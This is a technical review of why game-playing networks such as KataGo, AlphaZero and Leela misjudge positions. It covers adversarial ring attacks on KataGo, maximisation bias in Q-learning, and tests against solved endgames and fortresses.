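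In *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quotes a forum post in which Wu had described the idea more loosely. In Wu's description, the network follows the group in every direction and counts eyes as well as liberties. Counting an eye twice would be particularly serious, because two eyes make a group permanently safe.

The last part of the hypothesis explains why training does not correct the error. A method that handles rings correctly would have to track where each count came from. It would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity, but it could help in very few games, and even in those a large ring often survives anyway.

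Self-play could also hide the error. Both players use the same network, so the opponent also rates the ring as safe and may never try to capture it. If the ring's owner goes on to win, the final result supports the inflated estimate.

### How strong the evidence is for a double count

There is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error. Wu reports that the misjudgment disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the group inside is still surrounded. The error occurs whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside or are shared with the inner group. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, three other Go programs that learned by AlphaZero's method, and their policy and value predictions were badly wrong on rings too.

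The double count is still a conjecture. It would explain why a ring matters, but so would any other method of judging groups that fails on closed shapes. Wu is more than 70% confident, but only in the general idea that a convolutional network and a shortage of examples together produce the error.

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's developers had already given the network liberty counts as an input because it sometimes overlooked captures of very large groups. This complicates the simplest version of the view, since a network that receives these counts should have less need to count liberties itself. It may instead be double-counting eyes, or liberties that the group could gain later, but nobody has shown this.

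Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing the network's activations on positions with and without a ring. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, and earlier layers showed no similar pattern. The same channels differed between the original network and a version with extra training on rings. They did not stand out when the researchers made a similar change to a position whose ring was already broken, but they did, more faintly, when the ring was safe. The channels therefore seem to respond to the ring rather than to the danger.

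These channels may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer. The original and retrained networks begin to differ markedly around layer 21, and the researchers write that the channels at layer 26 "may not be the root cause". They did not ablate or patch the channels, so it is unknown whether the value estimate depends on them.

Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by training a probe to read a group's liberties or eyes from each layer, then applying it to matched positions with closed and broken rings. If the network counts twice, the reading should keep rising through the later layers on the closed ring and level off on the broken one. Little work of this kind exists. Haoxing Du, who had analysed Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in the same discussion as Wu that the analysis had not covered the ring attack and that a group studying a related problem in liberty counting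 had made little progress.

### Adding rings to the training data

If rings are too rare in self-play, adding more of them should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. Wu spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Within about two months, he reported a dramatic change in the policy and value predictions on many ring positions.

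The training worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against a KataGo network playing without search, and none of 400 games against the same network with search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new adversary against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023. KataGo's developers then added positions from the adversary's games to the training data, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which steered KataGo into larger, oblong rings and beat the May 2024 network.

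They also ran nine rounds of their own, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. In these rounds, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, far more than in KataGo's official training. The final adversary still won often. The table gives the adversaries' win rates in these experiments:

| KataGo network | Training on rings | At 4,096 visits | With a longer search |
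|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rise from 65% to 75% does not mean that KataGo got worse between December 2023 and May 2024. The adversary in the fourth row also beat the December network more often than its predecessor did, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. The win rates show that KataGo still mishandles rings, but they do not measure how wrong its value estimates remain, because they reflect the whole course of play.

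The May 2024 network was the last of its type. KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack those, so their results do not show how the later networks handle rings.

Rarity does not fully explain the results. The extra positions taught the network to handle particular kinds of ring, but this did not carry over to others. People can barely tell some of these kinds apart, and a player who knows how to beat one can usually beat them all. Wu offers an explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same experiments. Fights around rings vary in the ring's size and eyes, the number of liberties on each side and the strength of the group inside. Ordinary self-play covers the corresponding fights without rings reasonably well, but the network does not transfer enough of that knowledge to rings. An adversary therefore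 needs to find only one of many remaining gaps.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. Their "gift" adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It leads KataGo to give away two stones in order to capture one back. But the rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary's dead group comes back to life. Wu describes this as a blind spot of both the policy head and the value head. The same shape is usually harmless, and the network's raw predictions did not change when he changed the rule on repetition. Here, too, the network seems to have learned a shortcut that nearly always works and to apply it in the rare position where it fails.

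### Changing the network

Wu partly blames convolution, because it forces information to travel from neighbour to neighbour. A transformer can connect distant points within a single layer, so Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move, the resulting program plays as well as the best human professionals.

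An adversary trained against this program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The researchers also constructed a pair of positions on an 11 × 11 board. In the position with a ring, Black is winning, but the program estimated White's chances at 79.9% after 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Both estimates came from a short search. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the ring position was much more accurate, at 6.5%.

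The error can therefore occur without convolution, though convolution may still make it worse. The transformer had far less training than KataGo, and a deeper one might do better. KataGo has since added support for transformers, so researchers could test much stronger ones. A transformer may also learn to pass counts along a group, even though its design does not require it, because that method works on nearly all the positions it sees.

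Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. Another experiment suggests that self-play is not necessary for the failure either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a purely convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' adversarial games, they report an "attack probability" of 70.44% for this network, compared with 23.91% for a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers.

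These are not win rates from new games, and both networks had far less training than KataGo. But if a network that learned from human games is also vulnerable, the shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games, because large rings are rare in human games too. The hybrid's better result also suggests that changing the architecture can reduce the error, even if it does not remove it.

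### Ladders

Go programs also have trouble with ladders, a tactic that beginners often learn first. The defender has only one move that might save a threatened group, and the attacker has only one reply that renews the threat. The pattern then repeats one space further along a diagonal, often for dozens of moves. If the ladder reaches the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, the attacker captures the group. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, the defender escapes and usually leaves the attacker in a terrible position.

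According to Wang and colleagues, many Go programs misjudge ladders, even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo's developers wrote a separate routine that works out ladders and passes the results to the network. They could do this because people know exactly how ladders work, but the approach cannot correct errors that nobody knows about. Ju and colleagues changed the architecture instead, and their hybrid recognised ladders in human games with 80.01% accuracy, compared with 59.15% for the convolutional network.

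Ladders are far more common than large rings, so a shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation for ladder errors. In both patterns, a group's safety depends on distant stones, which a rule based on nearby stones will miss. The direction of the error can also differ, since a network that misreads a ladder may rate a doomed group as safe or a safe group as doomed. Neither study reports that one mistake is more common. The ladder results concern recognition and play, and do not separate the value head from the policy head.

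### Overrated safety and defensive play

The ring error is a feature bias toward rating groups as safe, since the program's value estimate is too high when its own group forms a large ring. This makes the program play less defensively, because it undervalues moves that would protect a group it wrongly rates as safe.

Some of Wang and colleagues' games suggest that more defensive play would have helped KataGo. Partway through training, the adversary regularly beat later KataGo networks playing without search but did worse against an early one. Their Go expert thinks that the early network was no better at recognizing the trap, but that it played more defensive moves when far ahead, many of them unnecessary, and some happened to save the group. This interpretation rests on a small sample of games and concerns only moves. KataGo did not lose any of the games the expert studied merely by playing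 too conservatively.

The difference between the two faults is easier to see in a simple model of the value estimate:

v = a + b·K̂

Here K̂ is the network's estimate of how safe a group is, b is the weight it gives to safety, and a covers everything else. With rings, K̂ is too high, but b may be reasonable. If a network overvalued defence, its K̂ would be accurate but its b would be too large. The network would give up territory or a promising attack to make a group slightly safer.

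Comparing matched positions can distinguish the two faults. If K̂ is inflated, the error should occur mainly with large rings and disappear when a player breaks the ring. If b is too large, the error should also occur in ordinary positions wherever one player's groups are safer than the other's. The remedies also differ, because lowering b to compensate for an inflated K̂ would reduce the error on rings but make the network undervalue safety everywhere else. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Tseng and colleagues provide strong evidence that K̂ is inflated but did not test whether b is too large.

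## The view that the learning rule itself biases the estimates

One common learning rule produces training targets that are too high on average, because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. More examples should help a network that misjudges rings because it rarely sees them, but they would not correct this bias, because the network would only learn the wrong values more exactly. AlphaZero learns from final results instead, so it largely avoids this overestimation. But its self-play includes deliberately random moves, which distort its value estimates in a different way.

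### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent moves its estimate towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The agent can therefore learn after every move, without waiting for the end of the game.

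This target can be too high even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose a player has four moves, each with a true value of 0, and estimates them with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. If the estimates happen to be 0.9, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.8, their average is correct, but the highest is 0.9. The highest estimate is at most x only if all four are, which has probability Φ(x)⁴, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is at most x. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest estimate, and its mean is

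E[max] = ∫ x · 4 φ(x) Φ(x)³ dx ≈ 1.03

where φ is the normal density. The agent learns a value of about 1.03 for a position worth 0. This error is called maximisation bias. It would be 0.56 with two moves and 1.54 with ten, and it grows in proportion to the size of the errors.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this bias after unexplained failures in tasks ranging from robotics to chess. They showed that if errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, n equally good actions raise the target by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. In their experiments with a simulated robot learning to drive to a goal, one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

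The bias is largest when all the actions are equally good, and disappears when the best action is so much better than the others that errors cannot make another action look best. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to be small in games, where few moves are usually good. That expectation may be too optimistic for chess, where many moves have the same value under perfect play.

### Using two estimators

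A remedy came in 2010, when van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, and training them on separate experience. To update A, the agent uses A to choose the best-looking action a* and B to value it:

r + γ Q_B(s′, a*)

To update B, the algorithm swaps the roles. In the four-move example, A's estimate for the move it chooses is still about 1.03 too high on average. But B's error for that move is independent of the choice, so B's estimate averages the true value of 0.

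Van Hasselt compared ordinary Q-learning with double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning valued every one-dollar bet at more than $22. A different learning rate reduced this to just under $10, and double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. Ordinary Q-learning's errors were so large because each inflated estimate became part of later targets, which inflated the next estimates further.

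Using two estimators can also make the values too low. Suppose one move is worth 0.2 and another 0, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 0.2. A picks the worse move about 24% of the time. B's estimate of the chosen move is correct on average, so the target averages 0.76 × 0.2, or about 0.15, which is below the true maximum of 0.2. With a single set of estimates, the target would average 0.24. Van Hasselt proved that, with unbiased estimates, the average from two estimators never exceeds the true maximum, and falls below it whenever A might choose a worse move.

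### Overestimation in Atari games

Roulette is a simple problem with very noisy rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested whether the bias also matters for large neural networks in games with no randomness. They studied DQN, an agent that combines Q-learning with a deep network and learns Atari video games from the screen. It trained on 200 million frames of each game. They then compared its value estimates with the discounted rewards it actually collected.

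DQN overestimated its rewards in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates grew out of control. The bias provably does not require independent errors. If four equally good actions have errors that add up to zero and a mean squared error of 1, the highest estimate is always at least about 0.58 too high.

DQN already kept an older copy of its network for computing targets. In the researchers' modified agent, Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the older copy values it. They left the other settings unchanged for the main comparison. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

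| Measure over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Median score, ordinary starts | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Mean score, ordinary starts | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Median score, starts taken from human play | 47.5% | 88.4% |

These scores measure how well an agent chooses actions, which is only loosely related to the accuracy of its value estimates. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its rewards. In Centipede, the score fell from 63% with DQN to 21% with Double DQN.

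Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, because the older copy of the network makes many of the same errors as the current one. They trained two sets of estimates that share most of a network, using each set to evaluate the actions chosen by the other. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised a robust average of the scores by 31%. Two fully separate networks often underestimated and raised the average by only 23%, so reducing overestimation further did not improve play further. A critic used in language-model training would risk the same overestimation if it learned from the maximum of its own estimates.

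### Learning from final results

AlphaZero's value head is trained on the final result of the game, so its target contains no maximum over estimates. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested using more actual rewards in the targets to reduce overestimation. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, describes the final result as an unbiased but highly variable target.

The variability comes partly from having only one result per game. The modified agent in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gets more results by starting self-play games from positions throughout the game tree, which makes the games shorter. In Connect Four, it completed more than 323 games per learning step, compared with AlphaZero's 147, and its value head had a lower training error, possibly because of the extra results. This variability makes estimates less precise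 but does not by itself bias them.

Even when an agent learns from final game results, choosing moves by their estimated values can bias those estimates. AlphaZero tends to play moves it overrates, and the results then correct the estimates, but it seldom plays moves it underrates, so it gets little evidence of those mistakes. An agent that lost a few early games after risky attacks could therefore stay too pessimistic about such attacks. The noise in AlphaZero's self-play should limit this effect but may not eliminate it.

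Some developers have also put estimates back into the target. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018) describes experiments that trained the value head on the average value from the tree search instead of the game result. The average is less sensitive to a single overrated move than a maximum would be. But if the value head overrates all positions with a well-defended king, that error enters the new targets too.

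### The effect of exploratory moves

A game's final result is an unbiased target for a position's value only if the agent plays as it does in training, where it sometimes chooses inferior moves on purpose. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) says this randomness includes random blunders, and notes that AlphaZero, unlike Leela, stops it after 15 moves by each player.

In an invented example, a player has a 5% chance of a random error at each critical move, and both sides otherwise play perfectly. An attack that wins only if the attacker finds three exact moves succeeds with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. With the other 14% counted as losses, the average result is 0.71:

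| Position, from one player's point of view | Exact value | Average result in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound attack that needs three exact moves | 1 | 0.71 |
| Quiet position that wins even after one error | 1 | about 1 |
| Unsound attack that fails only to three exact replies | −1 | −0.71 |

A perfectly calibrated value head would rate the quiet position well above the sound attack, although both are wins under perfect play. Compared with exact values, it would undervalue attacks that require precision, which could look like a preference for defence. Its estimate for the sound attack would also be too low for matches where the agent no longer plays random moves. But random errors by the defender make unsound attacks look better than they are, so the overall effect on attacking positions depends on how often sound and unsound attacks occur.

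If random moves stop after move 15, a defensive bias caused by exploration should be strongest early in the game and much weaker after that move, because later positions have no more random moves ahead of them. A bias that remained just as strong in later positions would probably have another cause.

There is some evidence that the choice of value target affects how well an agent plays. In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers (2021) constructed a small problem in which training with the original AlphaZero target does not find the best policy. Training with a greedy target, which values a position by the moves that look best in the search, does find it. On the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough, the greedy target and two other alternatives produced stronger agents and faster training than the original.

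Leela's developers made a similar but less formal observation when they trained another network on Leela's games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021), relying less on the first 50 plies (single moves by either side) seemed to help because the games contained random blunders, though the developers did not test this thoroughly. Both findings concern playing strength, and neither shows which positions the value head had misjudged. Using a greedy target also brings back the risk of maximisation bias, because the target is based on the moves that look best.

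### How the opponent's choices reduce the bias

In a single-player game, overestimates can accumulate as the agent learns backwards from the end. In a two-player game, if a position's value is overestimated for the opponent, it is underestimated for the player who moved there, so the error changes sign at each step.

To see the difference, suppose every position has four equally good moves, each new estimate adds an independent error of standard deviation 0.1, and there is no discounting. Each maximum then adds 1.03 × 0.1, or about 0.10. The table gives the average error from the point of view of the player to move:

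| Steps back from the end | One player | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | +0.21 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| 4 | +0.41 | 0 |

A similar bias arises in minimax search. Suppose each of four moves allows four replies, and all 16 resulting positions are worth 0 but their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The opponent's choice lowers the estimated value of each move by 1.03 on average, and the player's choice among the four moves adds back about 0.70. The final estimate is about 0.33 too low, compared with 1.03 too high when only the player chooses. These figures do not apply directly to AlphaZero, because its search averages its estimates.

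*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* suggests that this change of sign may be why learning from a maximum works well in board games. The study trained one agent on the maximum value over the next positions and another by AlphaZero's method, with the same amount of training data. In Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, the first agent's value estimates were closer to the exact values, even when AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move. None of the first agent's 20 training runs in either game became unstable.

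The comparison does not show that the errors cancelled, because it measured the size of each error, not its direction. AlphaZero's estimates may have been worse because of noisy results or because its training included fewer positions like those in the test. Exploratory moves are another possible cause. The maximum-trained agent made random moves 30% of the time during training, but its targets always used the best-looking move. Its more accurate estimates also did not guarantee better play. When the maximum-trained agent looked only one move ahead, it beat the 512-simulation AlphaZero agent in Hex but did slightly worse in Connect Four.

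Learning from estimates can fail for reasons other than taking a maximum. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go agent on an average of its own estimates that gave more weight to moves it rated higher. In all three initial attempts, the network ended up giving identical values. When the researchers started training with final results instead, all three attempts succeeded. They blame the failures on bias from the untrained network's random estimates.

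### Could the learning rule favour defence?

Maximisation bias could depend on a feature if the errors are larger where the feature is present. To show how errors can vary between states, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver fitted curves to a few known values. The curves were less accurate where the known values were further apart. They argue that learning from such estimates spreads false information about which states are better.

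Suppose an agent learns from targets based on the highest estimated value among the available moves, and its estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 for moves that keep its king well defended and 0.20 for moves that leave it exposed. With four equally good moves to choose from, the targets would be too high by about 0.05 on average if all four kept the king defended, and by about 0.21 if all four left it exposed. The agent would overrate positions with an exposed king more, so the bias would favour risk. The bias would favour defence only if the errors were larger in the defended positions, perhaps because the agent seldom reached them in training.

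Exploratory moves and underestimates that are rarely corrected are more plausible sources of a defensive bias in AlphaZero-style agents. None of these studies tested either possibility. The Atari studies averaged errors over all the states the agents visited, and the board-game studies measured average error or playing strength without separating attacking from defensive positions.

Four-in-a-row would be a suitable game for testing this view because its exact values are known. Researchers could train otherwise identical agents with different amounts of random play, then regress the errors in their value estimates on defensive and attacking features. If more randomness made the agents overrate defensive features more, the learning rule would be contributing to the bias. Comparing the agents' moves would show whether the change in the estimates also made them play more defensively.

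## What search and exact solutions show about the errors

The four explanations so far give different causes for the errors, but all depend on the assumption that the agents have a fault. One could argue instead that the value estimates are sound for their purpose and only look bad because researchers compare them with perfect play on unusual positions. Solved games and endgames are the best place to test this argument, because their exact values do not depend on any engine's estimates.

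### The case that the estimates are sound

The value head learns to predict the results of the agent's own games. If a player can win a position only by finding ten exact moves, and the agent usually misses one, then 0.2 is a better forecast of the agent's result than the exact value of 1. Raising the estimate to 1 could weaken the agent, because the search would favor positions that the agent usually fails to win.

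Puzzles also exaggerate the problem. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on difficult chess puzzles in *Diversifying AI*, and they say that chess players collected and composed these puzzles deliberately to trick computers. In such positions, the usual signs of an advantage, such as extra pieces, are misleading, so an evaluation that relies on them will fail even if it is accurate elsewhere. Training does little to correct these errors. If such positions make up one in 100,000 training positions, and the estimate is off by 1 in each, they add only 0.00001 to the average squared error. A network of limited size may reduce its loss more by improving slightly on ordinary positions.

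Besides, the agent searches before it moves, and search corrects nearly all of Leela's forgotten sacrifices.

Exact solutions can test this argument's predictions, but they cannot refute it by themselves, because it is about the agent's own results. If it is right, the errors should be concentrated in positions the agent seldom reaches, and they should shrink with search. They should disappear where the agent plays perfectly, because its own results there are the exact values.

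### Every position in tic-tac-toe

The tic-tac-toe agent in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* played perfectly from the empty board but misjudged some positions badly. Values range from −1 to 1, so a squared error above 1 means the estimate has the wrong sign. About 4% of all legal positions had a squared error above 3, which in a won position means an estimate below −0.73.

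The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. In the positions it had never visited, the average squared error was 1.44. These estimates were less accurate than a constant output of 0, which would never have a squared error above 1. When the researchers started each training game from a random legal position, the errors above 3 disappeared. The network could therefore represent the correct values but had not trained on the games it needed to learn them.

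This fits the prediction that errors concentrate in positions the agent rarely reaches. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the estimates correctly forecast the agent's own results, since an agent that plays perfectly from every position would always get the exact result. However, the researchers tested its play only from the empty board, and it may also play badly from the positions it rarely reaches. They also do not report value estimates after search. They base their conclusion that search hides the errors on the agent's perfect play despite them.

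The study finds both overestimates and underestimates, but it does not count them separately or relate them to features such as blocking, so it provides no evidence for or against a defensive bias.

It also measures how far the two heads disagree. The researchers turned the value head into a second policy,

π_v(a) = exp(v_a) / Σ exp(v_b)

where v_a is the value estimate, for the player who moves, of the position after move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. They then computed the divergence

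D = Σ π_p(a) ln(π_p(a) / π_v(a))

which is 0 if the two policies agree completely. By the paper's definition, π_p is the policy that comes from the search's visit counts, so D does not compare the value head with the raw policy head.

D can also be large when neither head has made an error. Because v lies between −1 and 1, π_v can favour one move over another by at most e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. In a position with one winning move and eight losing ones, a perfect value head gives the winning move only 48% under this formula, while a perfect policy gives it 100%, so D is 0.73. This may be why the agent trained from random positions had a higher average divergence than the ordinary one, even though its value estimates were much better. The individual cases in which the policy head picks a winning move and the value head predicts a loss are better evidence of disagreement than the average.

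The researchers looked for errors in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four by making the agent play the move with the lowest search probability. In 100,000 such games, they found 10,241 endgame positions with a squared error above 1 in tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The paper does not give the number of positions examined, so these counts cannot be converted into error rates. They do show that the agent makes many bad value estimates for positions just outside its usual games.

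### Connect Four and Chomp

Search does not guarantee perfect play even in modest games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero agents to play Connect Four and Chomp and checked their moves against exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it and everything below and to the right of it. The player who takes the top left square loses.

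The researchers also trained a second set of agents whose policy head learned from the solver's best moves in addition to the usual targets. The table shows how often the moves matched the solver's, in 60 complete games per agent type and in a small sample of positions reached by random moves:

| Game | Ordinary agent, full games | Ordinary agent, random positions | Agent with solver's moves, full games | Agent with solver's moves, random positions |
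|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 59% | 84.9% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 50% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 40% | 100% | 83% |

The ordinary agents made at least one mistake in every game, and in Connect Four the first mistake usually came on one of the first two moves. The second agent also made mistakes in all 60 of its games, although Kong and colleagues describe its Connect Four play as near-perfect in a conference abstract.

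Some of the Connect Four mistakes may be harmless. The solver scores faster wins higher, so if only the highest-scoring moves count as correct, a slower win counts as a mistake. Chomp does not have this problem, because any move that leaves the opponent in a lost position counts as correct. The figures for random positions are rough in both games, since each is based on only 34 to 56 positions.

On square Chomp boards, the ordinary agent matched the solver on every winning turn of the recorded games. The first player has a simple strategy on those boards, which is to take the square diagonally next to the losing corner, leaving two arms of equal length, and then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No such rule is known for rectangles in general, and the agent's failure there resembles the one in Nim.

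Kong and colleagues tested only moves chosen with search, not the policy head alone, so the benefit of search is unknown. They also did not compare the value head's output with the exact values. Training on the solver's moves improved the results while the search and the value targets stayed the same, which suggests that the ordinary move targets were part of the problem. The results do not show whether the errors favoured attack or defence, because Chomp has neither in the usual sense and the researchers did not sort the Connect Four mistakes into missed attacks and unnecessary blocks.

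### Leela against endgame tablebases

The best evidence for the sound-for-purpose view comes from chess. Haque and colleagues tested Leela on every legal position of the non-trivial three- and four-piece endgames in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The six four-piece endgames contain about 20.6 million such positions, and their counts add up to these error rates:

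| Network | Policy head alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none in the three-piece endgames. Training and search each removed most of the errors.

The remaining mistakes were in positions where a move's consequences lie far ahead. In queen-against-rook endgames, the search made mistakes only in wins with a distant checkmate, or in draws where a wrong move loses slowly. The policy head's error rate was also higher at distances with fewer positions in the tablebase. This hints that rarity matters here too, although the researchers did not count how often these positions occur in Leela's own games.

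A small search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In one pawn endgame, a pawn move wins and a king move draws. The policy head gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, but the value head rated the king move higher (0.15 against 0.11), so the search chose the king move. After about 2,200 simulations, the search had gone deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on, Leela played the pawn move. The value estimate for the winning move was far too low in this case, but Haque and colleagues reported error rates for moves and did not measure the value head's accuracy over the whole set.

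These mistakes do not lean clearly towards attack or defence. In queen against queen, the policy head failed more often in won positions (0.30%) than in drawn ones (0.03%), but in queen against rook it failed more often in drawn positions (2.0%) than in won ones (0.15%). *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) adds a five-piece endgame, queen and rook against queen, and finds that draws were much harder for Leela than wins. The side with the lone queen presumably has to find the saving move in most of those draws. If so, Leela was defending inaccurately rather than too much.

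### KataGo on solved Go endgames

Go has no tablebases, but researchers can solve some endgames by splitting the board into separate areas and calculating each one. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so the smallest mistake changes the winner. They also used a modified version of each problem, in which safe stones separate the areas more clearly, and two larger sets of mostly easier positions derived from these problems. The table shows how often KataGo's strong network chose a winning move:

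| Positions | Number | Policy head alone | Search of 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

More search did not reliably help. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the researchers increased the search from 100 to 102,400 visits. When KataGo played White against the solver from 120 positions that White should win, it won 109 games and lost 11.

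The estimates after search explain some of these failures. In one problem, only one move wins, but a search of more than 200,000 visits never settled on it. The search rated the winning move at about 30–34%, although its exact value is a certain win, and gave the losing moves similar figures. In a modified version of another problem, the search chose a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one because the losing moves kept high win rates. The search underestimated a winning move in the first problem and overestimated losing moves in the second, so the errors have no common direction. Husna and Müller suggest measuring the two kinds of error separately over a larger set.

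KataGo's value estimate for the first problem may still be an accurate forecast of its own results. If KataGo played the position against itself, White would miss the winning move but might still win if Black made a mistake later. White could plausibly win about a third of such games, but nobody has played them out. If the forecast is accurate, it is only because search fails to correct the choice of move.

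Some of the apparent weakness arises because KataGo's training mainly rewards winning, so a less valuable move that still wins is good enough. In positions from perfect games where one move gains the most in its area, KataGo with a short search found a winning move 97.6% of the time but the most valuable move only 85% of the time.

Husna and Müller report that KataGo often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move along a narrow corridor. These choices favored immediate gain over safety. The researchers describe the pattern from examples, which they did not count.

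### Fortresses and the Penrose positions

A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down, however much extra material it has. In a 1970 game between A. Petrosian and Hazai, Black had a losing position and offered his queen. White took it, Black closed the board with his pawns, and White's queen could not get in.

The best-known example is a chess position by the mathematician Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The pawns shut in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. An agent that generally overrates defence should overrate White, while one that relies on counting pieces should underrate White.

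Zahavy and colleagues recorded the value estimates of an AlphaZero agent for this position and for a second one by Penrose, in which White again has only pawns. They then trained another agent that also played games starting from puzzle positions:

| Position | Exact result | Value head | After search | Agent trained on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Penrose position | Draw | White wins | White loses | Draw |
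| Second Penrose position | Draw | White wins | Draw | Draw |

In the original position, the value after search underrates a defence that holds, as one would expect if the extra material dominates the evaluation. The value head on its own overrates the defence in both positions. This is weak evidence of a bias towards the defender, because the value head also predicts a win for White after king moves that lose. Its estimate therefore does not depend on whether the defence holds, and probably means little in a position so unlike the training games. The paper is unlikely to have simply reported the raw values from the wrong player's side, because the agent trained on puzzles has correct raw values for White's losing moves.

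Variations of the position give clearer evidence that material is responsible for the error. Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had only one bishop, but misjudged it when Black had two. In another version, White has the extra material but cannot make progress, and Stockfish evaluated White as winning. Both errors favoured the side with more material, which a preference for defence would not explain. Zahavy and colleagues used a web version of Stockfish below full strength, and its evaluations came after search, so they do not directly describe the value head of an AlphaZero agent.

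The researchers also measured how several engines did on the whole set of 53 positions, which includes other fortresses and variations. An engine solved a position if its value after search was within 0.25 of the exact value, with a loss counted as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. The shorter search took 2 minutes, or a million simulations for AlphaZero, and the longer one 20 minutes, or 100 million simulations:

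| Engine | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |

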